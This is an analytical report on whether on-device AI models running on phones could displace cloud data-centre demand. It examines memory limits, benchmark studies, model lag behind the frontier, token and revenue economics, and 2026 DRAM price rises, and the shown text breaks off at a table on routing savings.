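Chip designers can avoid some trips to the DRAM by putting more memory on the processor itself. Qualcomm's latest NPU has 50% more on-chip memory, which gives the model more room for intermediate results. But this kind of memory takes up too much space to hold the weights. In 2023, Patel and Wisdom calculated that even a 100-square-millimetre chip filled entirely with it, about the size of an iPhone's processor, could store only 0.6 gigabytes.

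### Qualcomm's separate AI chip

Qualcomm's planned companion chip would put a processor closer to the weights. Simons thinks it could bring desktop-class AI to phones and tablets. Shaik (2026), in *Qualcomm will unveil an AI coprocessor for phones and tablets at MWC*, repeats the aim of a 100-billion-parameter model by 2028.

An earlier report may describe the same chip. Sohail writes in *Qualcomm’s End Goal Of Partnering With China’s CXMT Revealed By Analyst* that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected a standalone NPU capable of 40 trillion operations per second, with 4 gigabytes of stacked DRAM that would be faster than ordinary phone memory. The chip would go into Chinese phones costing about $585 to $660. Sohail's site rated the rumour 55% likely.

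Four gigabytes of fast memory would hold 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A 100-billion-parameter model needs 50 gigabytes, so most of its experts would have to stay in ordinary DRAM or flash, and the fast memory would hold the ones used most. Energy is the harder problem. The iPhone 16 Pro uses at least 0.08 joules per billion parameters. At that rate, a model that uses 5 billion parameters per token would need at least 0.4 joules per token, or 12 watts at 30 tokens per second. To stay within 4 watts, the new chip would have to cut the energy per token by at least two-thirds.

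A separate chip is not automatically more efficient, even though shorter distances between memory and processor save energy. *LLM Inference at the Edge* also tested the Hailo-10H, an NPU module with its own memory, attached to a small Raspberry Pi computer. It ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 6.9 tokens per second without slowing down. The whole system drew less than 2 watts, or 0.27 joules per token, which is more than the Galaxy S24 Ultra used with its screen off. A 500-token reply took over a minute, so the module would suit work that can wait, such as summarising the day's messages overnight.

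Qualcomm is also developing High Bandwidth Compute, a design that bonds memory directly to processors. Counterpoint Research expects first-generation samples in mid-2027 and second-generation samples in 2028, and notes that nobody has independently tested the design. If the phone chip depends on this technology, few people are likely to own a phone with that chip before Baker's three years end. Kuo also doubted that buyers would pay extra for a separate NPU, since no app yet made good use of one and memory prices were rising.

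### The memory limit that SemiAnalysis forecast

Patel and Wisdom, writing for SemiAnalysis in May 2023, based their forecast on the same memory-bandwidth limit. They set the minimum acceptable speed at 8.3 tokens per second, which they estimated was enough for an average reader, and assumed that other apps and the KV cache would use half the phone's bandwidth. On those assumptions, an iPhone 14 could run a model of about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. They argued that a larger model would exclude too many of the phones people owned.

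This has held up well for models meant to run on most phones. Apple's basic model has 3 billion parameters, and in *The NPU in your phone keeps improving* (Whitwam, 2025), a MediaTek executive says the company's latest NPU can handle about 3 billion. Under the same assumptions, though, one of the best phones, the iPhone 18 Pro, could run a model with about 14 billion parameters at 4 bits. Those parameters would take up 7 gigabytes before counting the cache, about as much as the heaviest models Liquid AI ran on the 12-gigabyte iPhone 17 Pro. So on the best phones, a dense model becomes too slow and runs short of memory at about the same size.

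Patel and Wisdom were wrong to conclude that a model's weights had to be in DRAM rather than flash. Their reasons were that most phones read their storage at less than 1 gigabyte per second and that a dense model needs every weight for every token. Storage has since become several times faster, and Apple and Krause read only a small part of the model at a time. Krause's 177-billion-parameter model is more than forty times the size of the one that SemiAnalysis thought an iPhone 14 could run, and it generates text faster than their minimum speed.

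They also predicted that models on the scale of GPT-4 "could never hope to run on laptops and smartphones", even after five more years of hardware improvements. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi-K2 would still generate only about one token per second on a phone. Their five-year period ends in May 2028, seven months before Baker's three-year period does.

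## How much of today's demand a phone-sized model could serve

A good phone can now run a small model that produces text faster than its owner reads. For the bear case to hold, the answers must also be good enough that people stop paying for better ones, and the requests that move to phones must matter financially to the companies that lose them. Even if phones could answer most of what people ask ChatGPT, most of the work done in data centres might stay there.

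In *Intelligence Per Watt*, the largest test of answer quality, Hazy Research measured how often models that run on personal machines can replace much larger ones.

### How the study judged a million answers

The group collected just over a million questions that need only one reply. Half are real ChatGPT prompts from WildChat. Almost all the rest are reasoning questions from NaturalReasoning, many of them in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The group added 12,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam covering 285 disciplines. It left out chats that were garbled, duplicated, longer than 32,000 characters or not in English.

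More than 20 "local" models answered, meaning models that used no more than 20 billion parameters per token, whatever their total size. That definition includes GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which would need about 60 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, five times what a 12-gigabyte iPhone has.

For the multiple-choice tests, the group checked which option the model had picked. For the reasoning questions, another language model compared each answer with a reference answer. Chats usually have no single correct answer, so a judge model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, then the highest-ranked open model on a public leaderboard. The judge first wrote its own reply. If the prompt had one right answer, only correctness counted. Otherwise the judge also considered helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity. The local model succeeded if its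 reply won or tied.

Counting ties as successes makes sense for the bear case, because someone who gets an equally good answer for free has little reason to pay. But it makes a 50% success rate sound better than it is. A model that wins 10% of its comparisons and ties 40% would reach that rate while losing five times as often as it wins. Still, a losing answer may have been good enough for the person who asked.

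The choice of opponent matters more. The opponent was Qwen3-235B, an open model, and GPT-5 won or tied against it in only 81.9% of chats, compared with 89.2% for GPT-OSS-120B on the same chats. This is probably because several models answer everyday prompts about equally well and the judge's style preferences decide many close cases, rather than because OpenAI's free model is better at conversation than its flagship. That helps the bear case, since users may not notice the difference either, but it also means the test cannot measure how far local models trail the frontier in chat.

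The study is also inconsistent about which model was the judge. Its method description names GPT-4o, but its limitations list names Qwen3-235B. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing other models' answers with its own.

### What 88.7%, 71.3% and 38% each measure

| Result | What answered | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| 88.7% | Whichever of the 20-plus local models did best on each question | Various machines |
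| 71.3% | GPT-OSS-120B alone | Mac with 128 GB of memory |
| 38.0% | Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, on a subset of the questions | iPhone 16 Pro with 8 GB |

The study's headline figure of 88.7% counts a question as answered if any one of the local models got it right, so a real system would match it only if it always knew in advance which model to ask. If 20 models guessed blindly and independently on a question with ten options, there would be about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one was right. Real models know far more than blind guessers and tend to share mistakes, but choosing the best model after seeing the results still counts some lucky guesses as successes.

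The same effect explains why the best local answer beat the best answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on three of the four sets of questions. On the graduate exam, for example, the local models scored 77.0% and the frontier models 66.5%. Hazy Research points out that it was choosing from more than 20 local models and only three frontier ones. Klement's 81.2% and 98.6% also look like hindsight figures, because they are very close to the study's 80.7% and 98.4% for questions that at least one small model could handle.

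The 71.3% figure requires no hindsight and is essentially the unweighted average of GPT-OSS-120B's results on the four sets: 88.9% for chats, 64.9% for reasoning, 80.4% for MMLU Pro and 51.5% for the graduate exam. The two exams therefore carry half the weight, although they supply less than 4% of the questions. The chat result, which is much higher than the average, is more relevant to an argument about what ordinary people ask.

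Smaller models did worse on the chats. GPT-OSS-20B won or tied 77.3% of them, but at 4 bits it would take up most of a 12-gigabyte phone's memory. Qwen3-8B, which does fit, won or tied 50.2%. Qwen3-14B scored slightly lower, at 48.9%, so training, or the style a model learns from it, can matter more than size.

The only phone results are for a few models on an iPhone 16 Pro. Qwen3-4B scored 38.0%, ahead of Google's Gemma3-4B at 32.0% and a small IBM model at 28.5%. The same Qwen model at 4 bits scored 44.5% on a Mac. The group attributes the difference to coarser rounding in Apple's phone software and too little memory for the KV cache. It concludes that phones suit "the lightest queries".

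That phone dates from 2024 and the models from 2025, so 38% is too low for a new phone, but it is still a better starting point for the bear case than 88.7%. Answers to the reasoning questions could also be up to 32,768 tokens long, and an answer of that length would take that iPhone at least 18 minutes to generate.

Whether a local model can handle a request depends more on the request's difficulty than on its subject. At least one local model matched the reference on about 99% of chats about architecture and engineering, but on only about 41% of reasoning questions in the same field. A local model is therefore more likely to manage a polite email to a structural engineer than a check of the load on a beam.

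The study's results for reasoning are less reliable than those for chat. It gives the share of NaturalReasoning questions that at least one local model solved as 88.3% in one place and 63.0% in another. Elsewhere, GPT-OSS-20B, one of those local models, scores 67.3% alone, which is impossible if the 63.0% figure covers the same questions.

The best single local model on a desktop machine handled 23.2% of the questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. But the machines' memory also grew, from 24 gigabytes on a graphics card to 128 gigabytes on the Mac. The memory of Apple's Pro phones grew only from 8 gigabytes to 12, so phones cannot have shared in all of that improvement. About one in six of a sample of reasoning questions were too hard for nearly every local model, and success on those rose only from 3% to 5% in two years.

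The group describes local inference as "a practical complement to centralized infrastructure". It thinks local models can take over a large share of simple requests. Klement and Rosenthal draw a stronger conclusion from the group's data.

### Jobs with many steps

Agentic tasks are a harder test, because one bad step can ruin a long task. Hazy Research ran a small experiment with 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that use tools, and 80 command-line tasks from TerminalBenchV2. It ran the same open models on a Mac and on a server with eight Nvidia data-centre chips, compressing the Mac's copies to fit. The table shows the percentage of tasks each setup completed.

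| Tasks | Model | Mac | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2 | 16.4 |
| General assistant | Qwen3-30B | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Command line | MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5 | 39.7 |
| Command line | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2 | 30.4 |

The Mac lost 2.2 points each time, or fewer than two of the 80 tasks. Compressing an open model for a desktop therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly, even in long jobs. But the experiment, which the group calls a "sanity check", included no closed frontier model, so it doesn't measure how much performance a customer would lose by switching from one. In the best local result, the model completed fewer than two-fifths of the tasks.

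None of these runs used a phone, but Krause's compressed model completed most of its browser tasks on an iPhone. This suggests that a phone can hold a model good enough for some agent work, though each job would take a long time.

### How good phone models are at the end of 2026

The phone benchmark that Artificial Analysis launched in August is much more recent and tests the compressed versions of models that phones run. Each model's score is its average on five tests, which cover using software tools, following instructions, factual knowledge, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B led on 30 November with 69 out of 100, according to Rozier's *L'IA sur smartphone*.

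That is an impressive score for a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which would take up less than a gigabyte at 4 bits per parameter. But the model needs time to reason. When the benchmark cuts off each answer at the length an iPhone 18 Pro can write in one minute, the best score falls to 52. An older Liquid AI model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, earns that score, and LFM3-1.7B drops to second. Phone owners can use a considerably better model if they are willing to wait several minutes for an answer.

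A score of 69 does not mean that the phone can handle 69% of what people want. The tests leave out requests such as making a letter sound friendlier or suggesting a week of dinners, which are easier than graduate science and far more common. The tests do cover factual knowledge, where small models are weak, and this weakness matters when people use a chatbot to look something up. A phone can partly make up for it by searching the web and having the model read the results, but this makes the prompt longer.

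Rankings of small models also depend on the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, which uses a broader index of ability, ranks K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B above LFM3-1.7B.

### How many months behind the frontier

A small model's quality can also be measured as a lag, the time since the best model in the world first did as well. Tunguz (2026), in *Pocket Power*, puts the lag at 23 months for phones and three to four months for laptops. His phone example is Google's Gemma 4 E4B, released in April 2026, which he considers a match for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

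Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, was more cautious about larger machines. In August 2025 it estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Its data include several models small enough for a phone, so their lag can be calculated the same way. The table shows two from 2025. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

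| Phone-sized model | Test | Score | First frontier model to do as well | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, May 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 61 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, May 2025 | MMLU Pro | 74 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 12 months |
| Hunyuan-4B, August 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 61 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 11 months |
| Hunyuan-4B, August 2025 | MMLU Pro | 52 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 17 months |

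Both models lag further on MMLU Pro, which depends more on broad knowledge. Epoch AI adds that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. A lag of one to two years seems a reasonable estimate for phones.

These estimates use different methods, so they can't show whether the phone lag is shrinking. Several series of estimates cover open-weight models of any size, but their trends conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months and a May 2026 estimate of four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag falling from nearly 10 months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025.

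The last two differ partly because they start at different points. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, matched a frontier model that was almost 10 months old. Its R1 reasoning model, released a month later, was much closer to the best model at the time. Open models therefore appear to be catching up if the trend starts with V3, but falling behind if it starts with R1.

Whether a test's questions are public makes an even larger difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, whether they mean to or not. Users' requests are more like the secret questions, because no developer has seen them before.

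One hint that progress at the smallest sizes has been slow is that Alibaba's Qwen3 4B 2507, from August 2025, was still among the top four on Artificial Analysis's list of models with up to 4 billion parameters. LFM3-1.7B ranks alongside it with less than half as many parameters, so some of the progress has gone into making models smaller and faster. Overall, the evidence suggests that the lag is fairly steady rather than shrinking.

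Even a steady lag would support much of Baker's argument. If phones stay 23 months behind, a phone bought in December 2028 will run a model that scores about as well on tests as the best models of January 2027. Judging by how people use today's chatbots, many would be content with that.

But the frontier will have moved well ahead in those 23 months. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points in early 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A late version of GPT-4o scored 129, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scored 158. A phone model as capable as GPT-4o was therefore 29 points behind, more than three times the gap for the best open models.

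According to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, this pattern will persist. Once an open model can do a task, that task becomes far cheaper, but the best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". If so, phones will keep taking over old kinds of work while frontier companies sell new ones, and the bear case depends on how much spending goes to the old kinds.

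### Demand by requests

Much of the demand, measured by number of requests, looks suitable for phones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the subject, classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT up to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults used it. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% at the start of the study's comparison period.

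Programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to a summary by United Nations University, but with more than 2.5 billion messages a day, that is over 100 million of them. In many writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit or comment on text they supply, which suits a small model because the facts are already in the prompt.

These categories describe topics and don't show how hard the questions were. "Practical guidance" covers both a stretching routine and a plan for managing diabetes. A phone model would also have to do well on "seeking information" requests, where it is weakest.

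If Qwen3-8B's 50.2% in the chat results also held for ChatGPT's traffic, a phone could match a large open model on about half the messages. WildChat is an imperfect sample of that traffic, because 47% of its prompts concern the arts, design, entertainment and media, and 18% concern computing and mathematics. Newer phone-sized models should do better than half, and users would accept some of the answers the judge marked down. A good phone could plausibly handle most consumer chat messages by the end of 2026, although nobody has yet measured this directly.

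### Demand by tokens

The number of requests is a poor measure of how much work data centres do, because requests differ enormously in length. If a hypothetical service handled 800 chats of 500 tokens each and 200 agent tasks of 50,000 tokens each, the chats would make up 80% of requests but only about 4% of tokens.

- Chats: 800 × 500 = 400,000 tokens
- Agent tasks: 200 × 50,000 = 10,000,000 tokens

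If every chat moved to phones, the service would lose 80% of its requests but only 400,000 of its 10.4 million tokens, or about 4%. If phones were good enough for half the chats, it would lose 40% of its requests and 2% of its tokens.

The result depends heavily on how common agent tasks are. Each agent task uses as many tokens as 100 chats, so chats make up half the tokens when about one request in 100 is an agent task.

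| Agent tasks per 1,000 requests | Chats' share of requests | Chats' share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 4% |
| 40 | 96% | 19% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 91% |

A consumer chatbot in 2025 probably belonged near the bottom of this table, where phones could serve nine-tenths of the tokens. A company selling coding agents in 2026 belongs near the top, where phones could serve almost none.

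Token counts also overstate how much computing agents need. An agent rereads the same files and instructions at every step, and a server can reuse the results stored in its KV cache. Suppose nine-tenths of each agent task is repeated text, which takes a tenth as much computing as new text. A 50,000-token task then counts as 9,500 tokens, and the chats' share of the total in the first example rises from 4% to 17%, still far below their 80% share of requests.

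Reasoning has a similar effect within ordinary chatbots. According to Altman's figures from August 2025, 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day. If 100 people each send five quick messages of 500 tokens, they use 250,000 tokens in total. If seven of them also ask one question that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, those questions make up 1.4% of requests and 22% of tokens. If 24 of them do, the questions make up under 5% of requests and almost half the tokens. A phone could handle the quick messages, but the reasoning would still run in the cloud.

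In 2026, a few hundred companies were processing tokens on roughly the same scale as ChatGPT, a consumer chatbot used by a tenth of the world's adults. The 375 or more large cloud customers in the July Asia Times essay together processed at least a trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages come to about 1.25 trillion tokens, assuming 500 tokens each.

This comparison is rough. The ChatGPT figures are from 2025, and both numbers have surely grown since. Counting the earlier messages that ChatGPT reprocesses in long conversations would raise its total, and the other total omits many smaller businesses. Still, the comparison suggests that moving every consumer chat to phones would have removed a substantial part of 2025 token traffic. That share would be much smaller in a year or two if agent use keeps growing as fast as Thompson expects.

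### Demand by revenue

Investors care most about revenue, which isn't exactly proportional to requests or tokens. In the example of 1,000 requests, suppose four people account for the 800 chats over one month, and only one of them pays for a $20 subscription. Suppose also that a business pays $10 per million tokens for the agent tasks.

| Measure | Chats | Agent tasks | Chats' share |
|---|---|---|---|
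| Requests | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Tokens | 0.4 million | 10 million | 4% |
| Revenue | $20 | $100 | 17% |

Chats account for a larger share of revenue than of tokens because subscribers pay a flat price for fairly light use. These subscribers are therefore profitable, and losing one reduces revenue proportionally more than it reduces computing.

Anthropic is much closer to the top of the earlier table than the bottom. Businesses that pay by use supply about 80% of its revenue. Everything else, including subscriptions, came to about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If phones took half of that, Anthropic would lose about a tenth of its revenue. Some business use is also simple work, such as sorting customer emails, and companies may move it to cheaper models. Most of that work would go to other servers or the companies' own machines, because the emails aren't stored on phones.

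OpenAI depends more on consumers. Every 50 million people who pay $20 a month bring in $12 billion a year, about 11% of the $105 billion in combined revenue that You and Bye estimated for OpenAI and Anthropic in August. On a typical day, three-quarters of Plus subscribers used no reasoning model. If the same share of those 50 million people cancelled, OpenAI would lose $9 billion a year, which would be serious for OpenAI but is less than 9% of the two companies' combined revenue. This probably overstates how many would leave, since people who don't need a reasoning model one day may need one on another.

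Hazy Research reaches a far larger economic figure by sorting its questions by occupation and weighting each model's success by the size of the matching part of the US economy. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B's chat answers cover $20.3 trillion, or 69.6% of US economic output. The same calculation for reasoning questions gives only 23.3%, even with the much larger Qwen3-235B. The group warns that these are upper limits on the work that local models might help with. Farming, for example, also takes physical work that a good answer can't do. The figures don't measure what anyone would pay for the answers.

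Subscription revenue also doesn't fall in proportion to use. A business that pays by the token and moves 60% of its tokens elsewhere pays 60% less, but a subscriber who moves 60% of her messages to her phone still pays $20 a month until she cancels. Whether she cancels depends on how well the phone handles her hardest requests. Suppose she asks ten questions a day and the phone has a 90% chance of answering each one acceptably. If its failures are independent, it will answer all ten acceptably on only about 35% of days. With a 99% chance per question, that rises to about 90% of days.

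She could instead use the phone for most things and the free version of ChatGPT for the rest. OpenAI would then lose the $20 and still have to answer her hardest questions. A phone that handles 90% of requests could therefore hurt a company that depends on subscriptions more than the drop in tokens alone would, because the remaining requests are the expensive ones.

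## What a local answer costs compared with a cloud answer

Once a phone can run a model, each additional answer is almost free for its owner, as Baker's phone model was supposed to be. But making the phone able to run the model costs much more, and that cost rose steeply in 2026.

### One more answer

Hazy Research's iPhone used about 350 joules per query. Charging losses might raise that to 450 joules from the wall, or 0.000125 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.0025 cents at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ten queries a day would cost about 9 cents a year. Even the agent job that would use almost half an iPhone's charge needs only about a fifth of a cent of electricity.

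Battery wear can cost more than the electricity. If a replacement battery costs $100 and lasts for 1,000 full charges, each charge costs 10 cents in battery wear. At about 160 queries per charge, that adds 0.06 cents per query, or about $9 for ten queries a day over four years. But batteries age even with little use, and an owner who replaces the phone before the battery wears out pays nothing extra.

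### Being able to answer

An iPhone needs 12 gigabytes of DRAM to run Apple's larger model. With 8, it can run only the small one. If the extra 4 gigabytes cost $14 each and the owner keeps the phone for four years, the extra memory costs $56, or 3.8 cents a day, however often the owner uses the model.

| Answers per day | Memory cost per answer | Electricity per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents | 0.0025 cents |
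| 10 | 0.38 cents | 0.0025 cents |
| 100 | 0.038 cents | 0.0025 cents |

At ten answers a day, the memory costs about 150 times as much as the electricity.

The $14 is an estimate for the end of 2026. The research firm Sigmaintell put a 12-gigabyte phone memory chip at $77.10 in the first quarter and $145.90, or about $12 per gigabyte, in the second (Saleem, *Apple Is In For A Sticker Shock In Q3*). TrendForce, another research firm, projected a further rise of 8–13% in the third quarter (*Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*) and expected a smaller one in the fourth (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*). Some buyers have signed long-term contracts at up to $21 per gigabyte (Saleem, *Mobile DRAM Prices Expected To Increase By ~100% Quarter-Over-Quarter*), which would make the extra memory cost $84. The phone's owner may also pay the manufacturer's profit margin.

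Someone who would have bought a 12-gigabyte phone anyway, for games or the camera, gets the memory for local AI at no extra cost. Apple's design makes this more likely because it leaves most of the memory free for other apps. The Pixel 10 reserves 3 gigabytes for Google's AI, which would cost its owner $42 at $14 per gigabyte.

Larger models make local answers much more expensive. The 50 gigabytes of DRAM needed for Qualcomm's planned 100-billion-parameter phone model would cost $700, or almost 5 cents per answer at ten answers a day over four years. A $20-a-month subscription costs $960 over the same period, so the memory would be cheaper, but the owner would have to pay for it upfront. Keeping most of the model in flash would avoid much of this cost but make answers slower.

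### Why phone memory became so expensive

Memory for phones and data centres comes from the same few manufacturers. In September, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reported that they were moving production from phone memory to server DRAM and HBM, the stacked memory in AI chips. Multi-year supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity, according to a forecast by the market research firm IDC in 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). IDC expects supply to stay tight until at least the second half of 2028.

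Memory prices rose fastest in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the price of the type of DRAM used in the best phones would rise by 78–83% in those three months. By August, memory prices were five to seven times as high as at the start of 2025, according to TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026). The extra 4 gigabytes that now cost $56 would have cost around $10 at the start of 2025.

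DRAM price increases have since slowed but not stopped. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast rise of 10–15% for general-purpose DRAM in the fourth quarter. For 2027, TrendForce expects quarterly rises to shrink from 5–10% at the start of the year to 0–5% by the end, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, the 2027 rises would add between 8% and 31% over the year.

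Even Apple could not avoid the increase. TrendForce estimated that the parts for a 256-gigabyte iPhone 18 Pro would cost about 38% more than its predecessor's, and that memory's share of the total would rise from around 10% to 34%. If the old parts cost $100, the new ones would cost about $138, and memory would account for about $37 of the $38 increase.

Apple absorbed some of the higher cost of parts. The iPhone 18 Pro went on sale at $1,199, and IDC's *iPhone Event* (2026) says the price increases were smaller than IDC's analysts had expected. Makers of cheap phones have less profit to give up. Counterpoint Research's *Global Memory Price Tracker and Forecast, August 2026* (2026) found that the parts for a low-end phone cost 70% more in the second quarter than a year earlier.

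People are buying fewer phones as a result. Shipments fell a record 22% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC expects shipments to fall 14% in 2026 as a whole and another 12.6% in 2027, when the average phone will cost $682, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). That would leave 2027 shipments at 953 million, almost a quarter below 2025.

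### How many phones have 12 gigabytes

TrendForce projects that new phones will have an average of 8.5 gigabytes of memory in 2026, up 10% from a year earlier. The average is rising largely because manufacturers are making fewer of the cheapest phones and phasing out those with 2 or 3 gigabytes. Among high-end phones, 12 gigabytes is becoming standard and 16 is becoming rarer. Mid-range phones are going back to 8, and most entry-level phones have about 4.

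New phones averaged about 7.7 gigabytes of memory in 2025, and by IDC's count about 42% of them were low-priced. If the low-priced phones averaged 4 gigabytes and all the others had either 8 or 12, a rough estimate is that 35% of new phones met Apple's and Google's 12-gigabyte minimum. If the low-priced phones averaged 6 gigabytes instead, the estimate falls to 14%.

The share among phones in use is probably lower, perhaps between a tenth and a quarter, because people keep phones for several years and older ones have less memory. Among iPhones, only models released since September 2025 qualify.

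The share will rise as people replace their phones, but the shortage slows this down. Some buyers replaced their phones early in 2026 to avoid later price rises, and TrendForce expects them to wait longer before the next one. IDC forecasts that iPhone shipments will fall by only 2.8% in 2027 while Android shipments fall by 15.8%. That would raise the share of new phones made by Apple, which has done the most to run AI on phones, from 23% to 26%.

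### How the data-centre boom holds phones back

As technology companies spend more on AI servers, phone makers have to pay more for memory, so the data centres that edge AI is supposed to make unnecessary are also making it more expensive. Phone makers respond by keeping memory at 12 gigabytes, raising prices or dropping phone models, which leaves fewer people with a phone that can run a good AI model.

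TrendForce notes that the high prices are pushing some phone makers towards apps that use less memory and services that rely more on the cloud, which is the opposite of the shift Baker feared. Hazy Research warned that continued price rises could slow the spread of larger local models.

Expensive memory raises costs for cloud companies too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts DRAM and flash at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and forecasts 68% in 2027, with total spending up 50%. For every $100 spent in 2026, the companies would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. The whole increase would therefore go on memory, and much of it would pay for higher prices rather than more equipment.

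If demand for data centres fell, the same process would run in reverse. Manufacturers would have spare capacity, memory would become cheaper, and phone makers could afford to fit more of it. More requests could then move to phones, which would reduce demand for data centres further. So a fall that began for some other reason, such as tighter lending, could make Baker's bear case more likely.

DRAM prices have a lot of room to fall. Saleem cites an estimate by Daishin Securities that the operating margin on general-purpose DRAM could reach 90% in 2026. At that margin, a gigabyte that sells for $14 costs $1.40 to make. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* puts the three largest manufacturers' expected DRAM operating income for 2026 to 2028 at about $1.7 trillion, and much of that depends on prices staying high.

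Cheaper memory would also make cloud answers cheaper, though by less. If memory prices halved, the extra 4 gigabytes in a phone would cost half as much, while the equipment that cloud companies bought in 2026 would cost about a quarter less.

All of this would take time. Long-term supply agreements would delay the fall in prices, phone makers settle their designs well before launch, and owners replace their phones only every few years. Even if data-centre spending collapsed in 2027, most people's phones would probably still have too little memory when Baker's three years end in December 2028.

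### Sixty-four answers at once

Hazy Research and Together AI measured how much energy batching saves by running Qwen3-8B on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, first with one request at a time and then with 64 together. Energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548. The chip drew about three and a half times as much power, 883 watts instead of 255, while handling 64 times as many requests at once.

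Dividing energy by power gives a time of about 25 seconds for a single query and about 40 seconds for the batch of 64. Each user in the batch waited 15 seconds longer, but the chip completed about 41 times as many queries per hour. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, the chip costs 2.8 cents per query when it serves one person and 0.07 cents when it serves 64. Batching therefore reduces the chip cost per query by an even larger percentage than it reduces the energy.

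Other models benefited as well. Measured by correct answers per joule, the gain was 11-fold for Qwen3-14B and almost 20-fold for GPT-OSS-120B.

The B200 used more energy than the iPhone, 548 joules against 350, but it ran a model twice the size and probably wrote more tokens. The phone could have written at most about 1,100 tokens in the time it took, while a B200 can write several thousand in 25 seconds. If the answers in the B200's batch averaged 5,000 tokens, it used 0.11 joules per token, about a third of the phone's minimum. Including the rest of the server and its cooling would narrow the gap.

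Running the same model, a B200 with a batch of 64 gave about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as a Mac serving one person. The true ratio is probably smaller, because Hazy Research's figures imply that the Mac drew about 350 watts, which seems too high.

A phone could batch requests from several apps, as Hazy Research suggests, but few people need many answers at once. An owner who asks ten questions a day, at 37 seconds each, uses the model for about six minutes, or 0.4% of the day. Most of the cost of a local answer comes from buying hardware that spends so little time on AI.

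### What the cloud charges for a small model

Batching lets cloud companies sell answers from small models very cheaply. The table uses prices that Hazy Research recorded on OpenRouter in August 2025 to show the cost of a request with 1,000 tokens in the prompt and 1,000 in the answer. It also shows how many such answers the phone would have to give each day for four years to recoup the cost of its extra 4 gigabytes of memory.

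| Cloud model | Price per answer | Answers a day for the phone to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 cents | about 260 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.017 cents | about 260 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.075 cents | about 53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.11 cents | about 36 |
| Frontier model, at an assumed $10 per million tokens written | 1 cent | about 4 |

At these prices, a phone's extra memory pays for itself if the phone replaces four frontier-model answers a day. If it instead replaces answers from a cloud model about the size of the one on the phone, it needs 260 a day, more than its battery could supply on one charge. The price list shows Qwen3-4B, the model that ran on the iPhone, at $0 in the cloud, though free offers like that usually limit how much a customer can use.

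These prices were more than a year old by the end of 2026. More expensive memory has since raised the cost of cloud computing, while better chips and software have lowered it. Even if the price of the 8-billion-parameter model tripled, the phone would have to generate almost 80 answers a day to break even.

### Where the savings from routing come from

Hazy Research also simulated a system that split 80.2 million queries between local machines and the cloud over 24 hours. A router sent each query either to one of four small models on a Mac, which answered one query at a time, or to Qwen3-235B on an Nvidia H200, which answered 16 at a time. The table shows the system's percentage savings compared with sending every query to Qwen3-235B.

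| Router | Energy | Computing | Cost |
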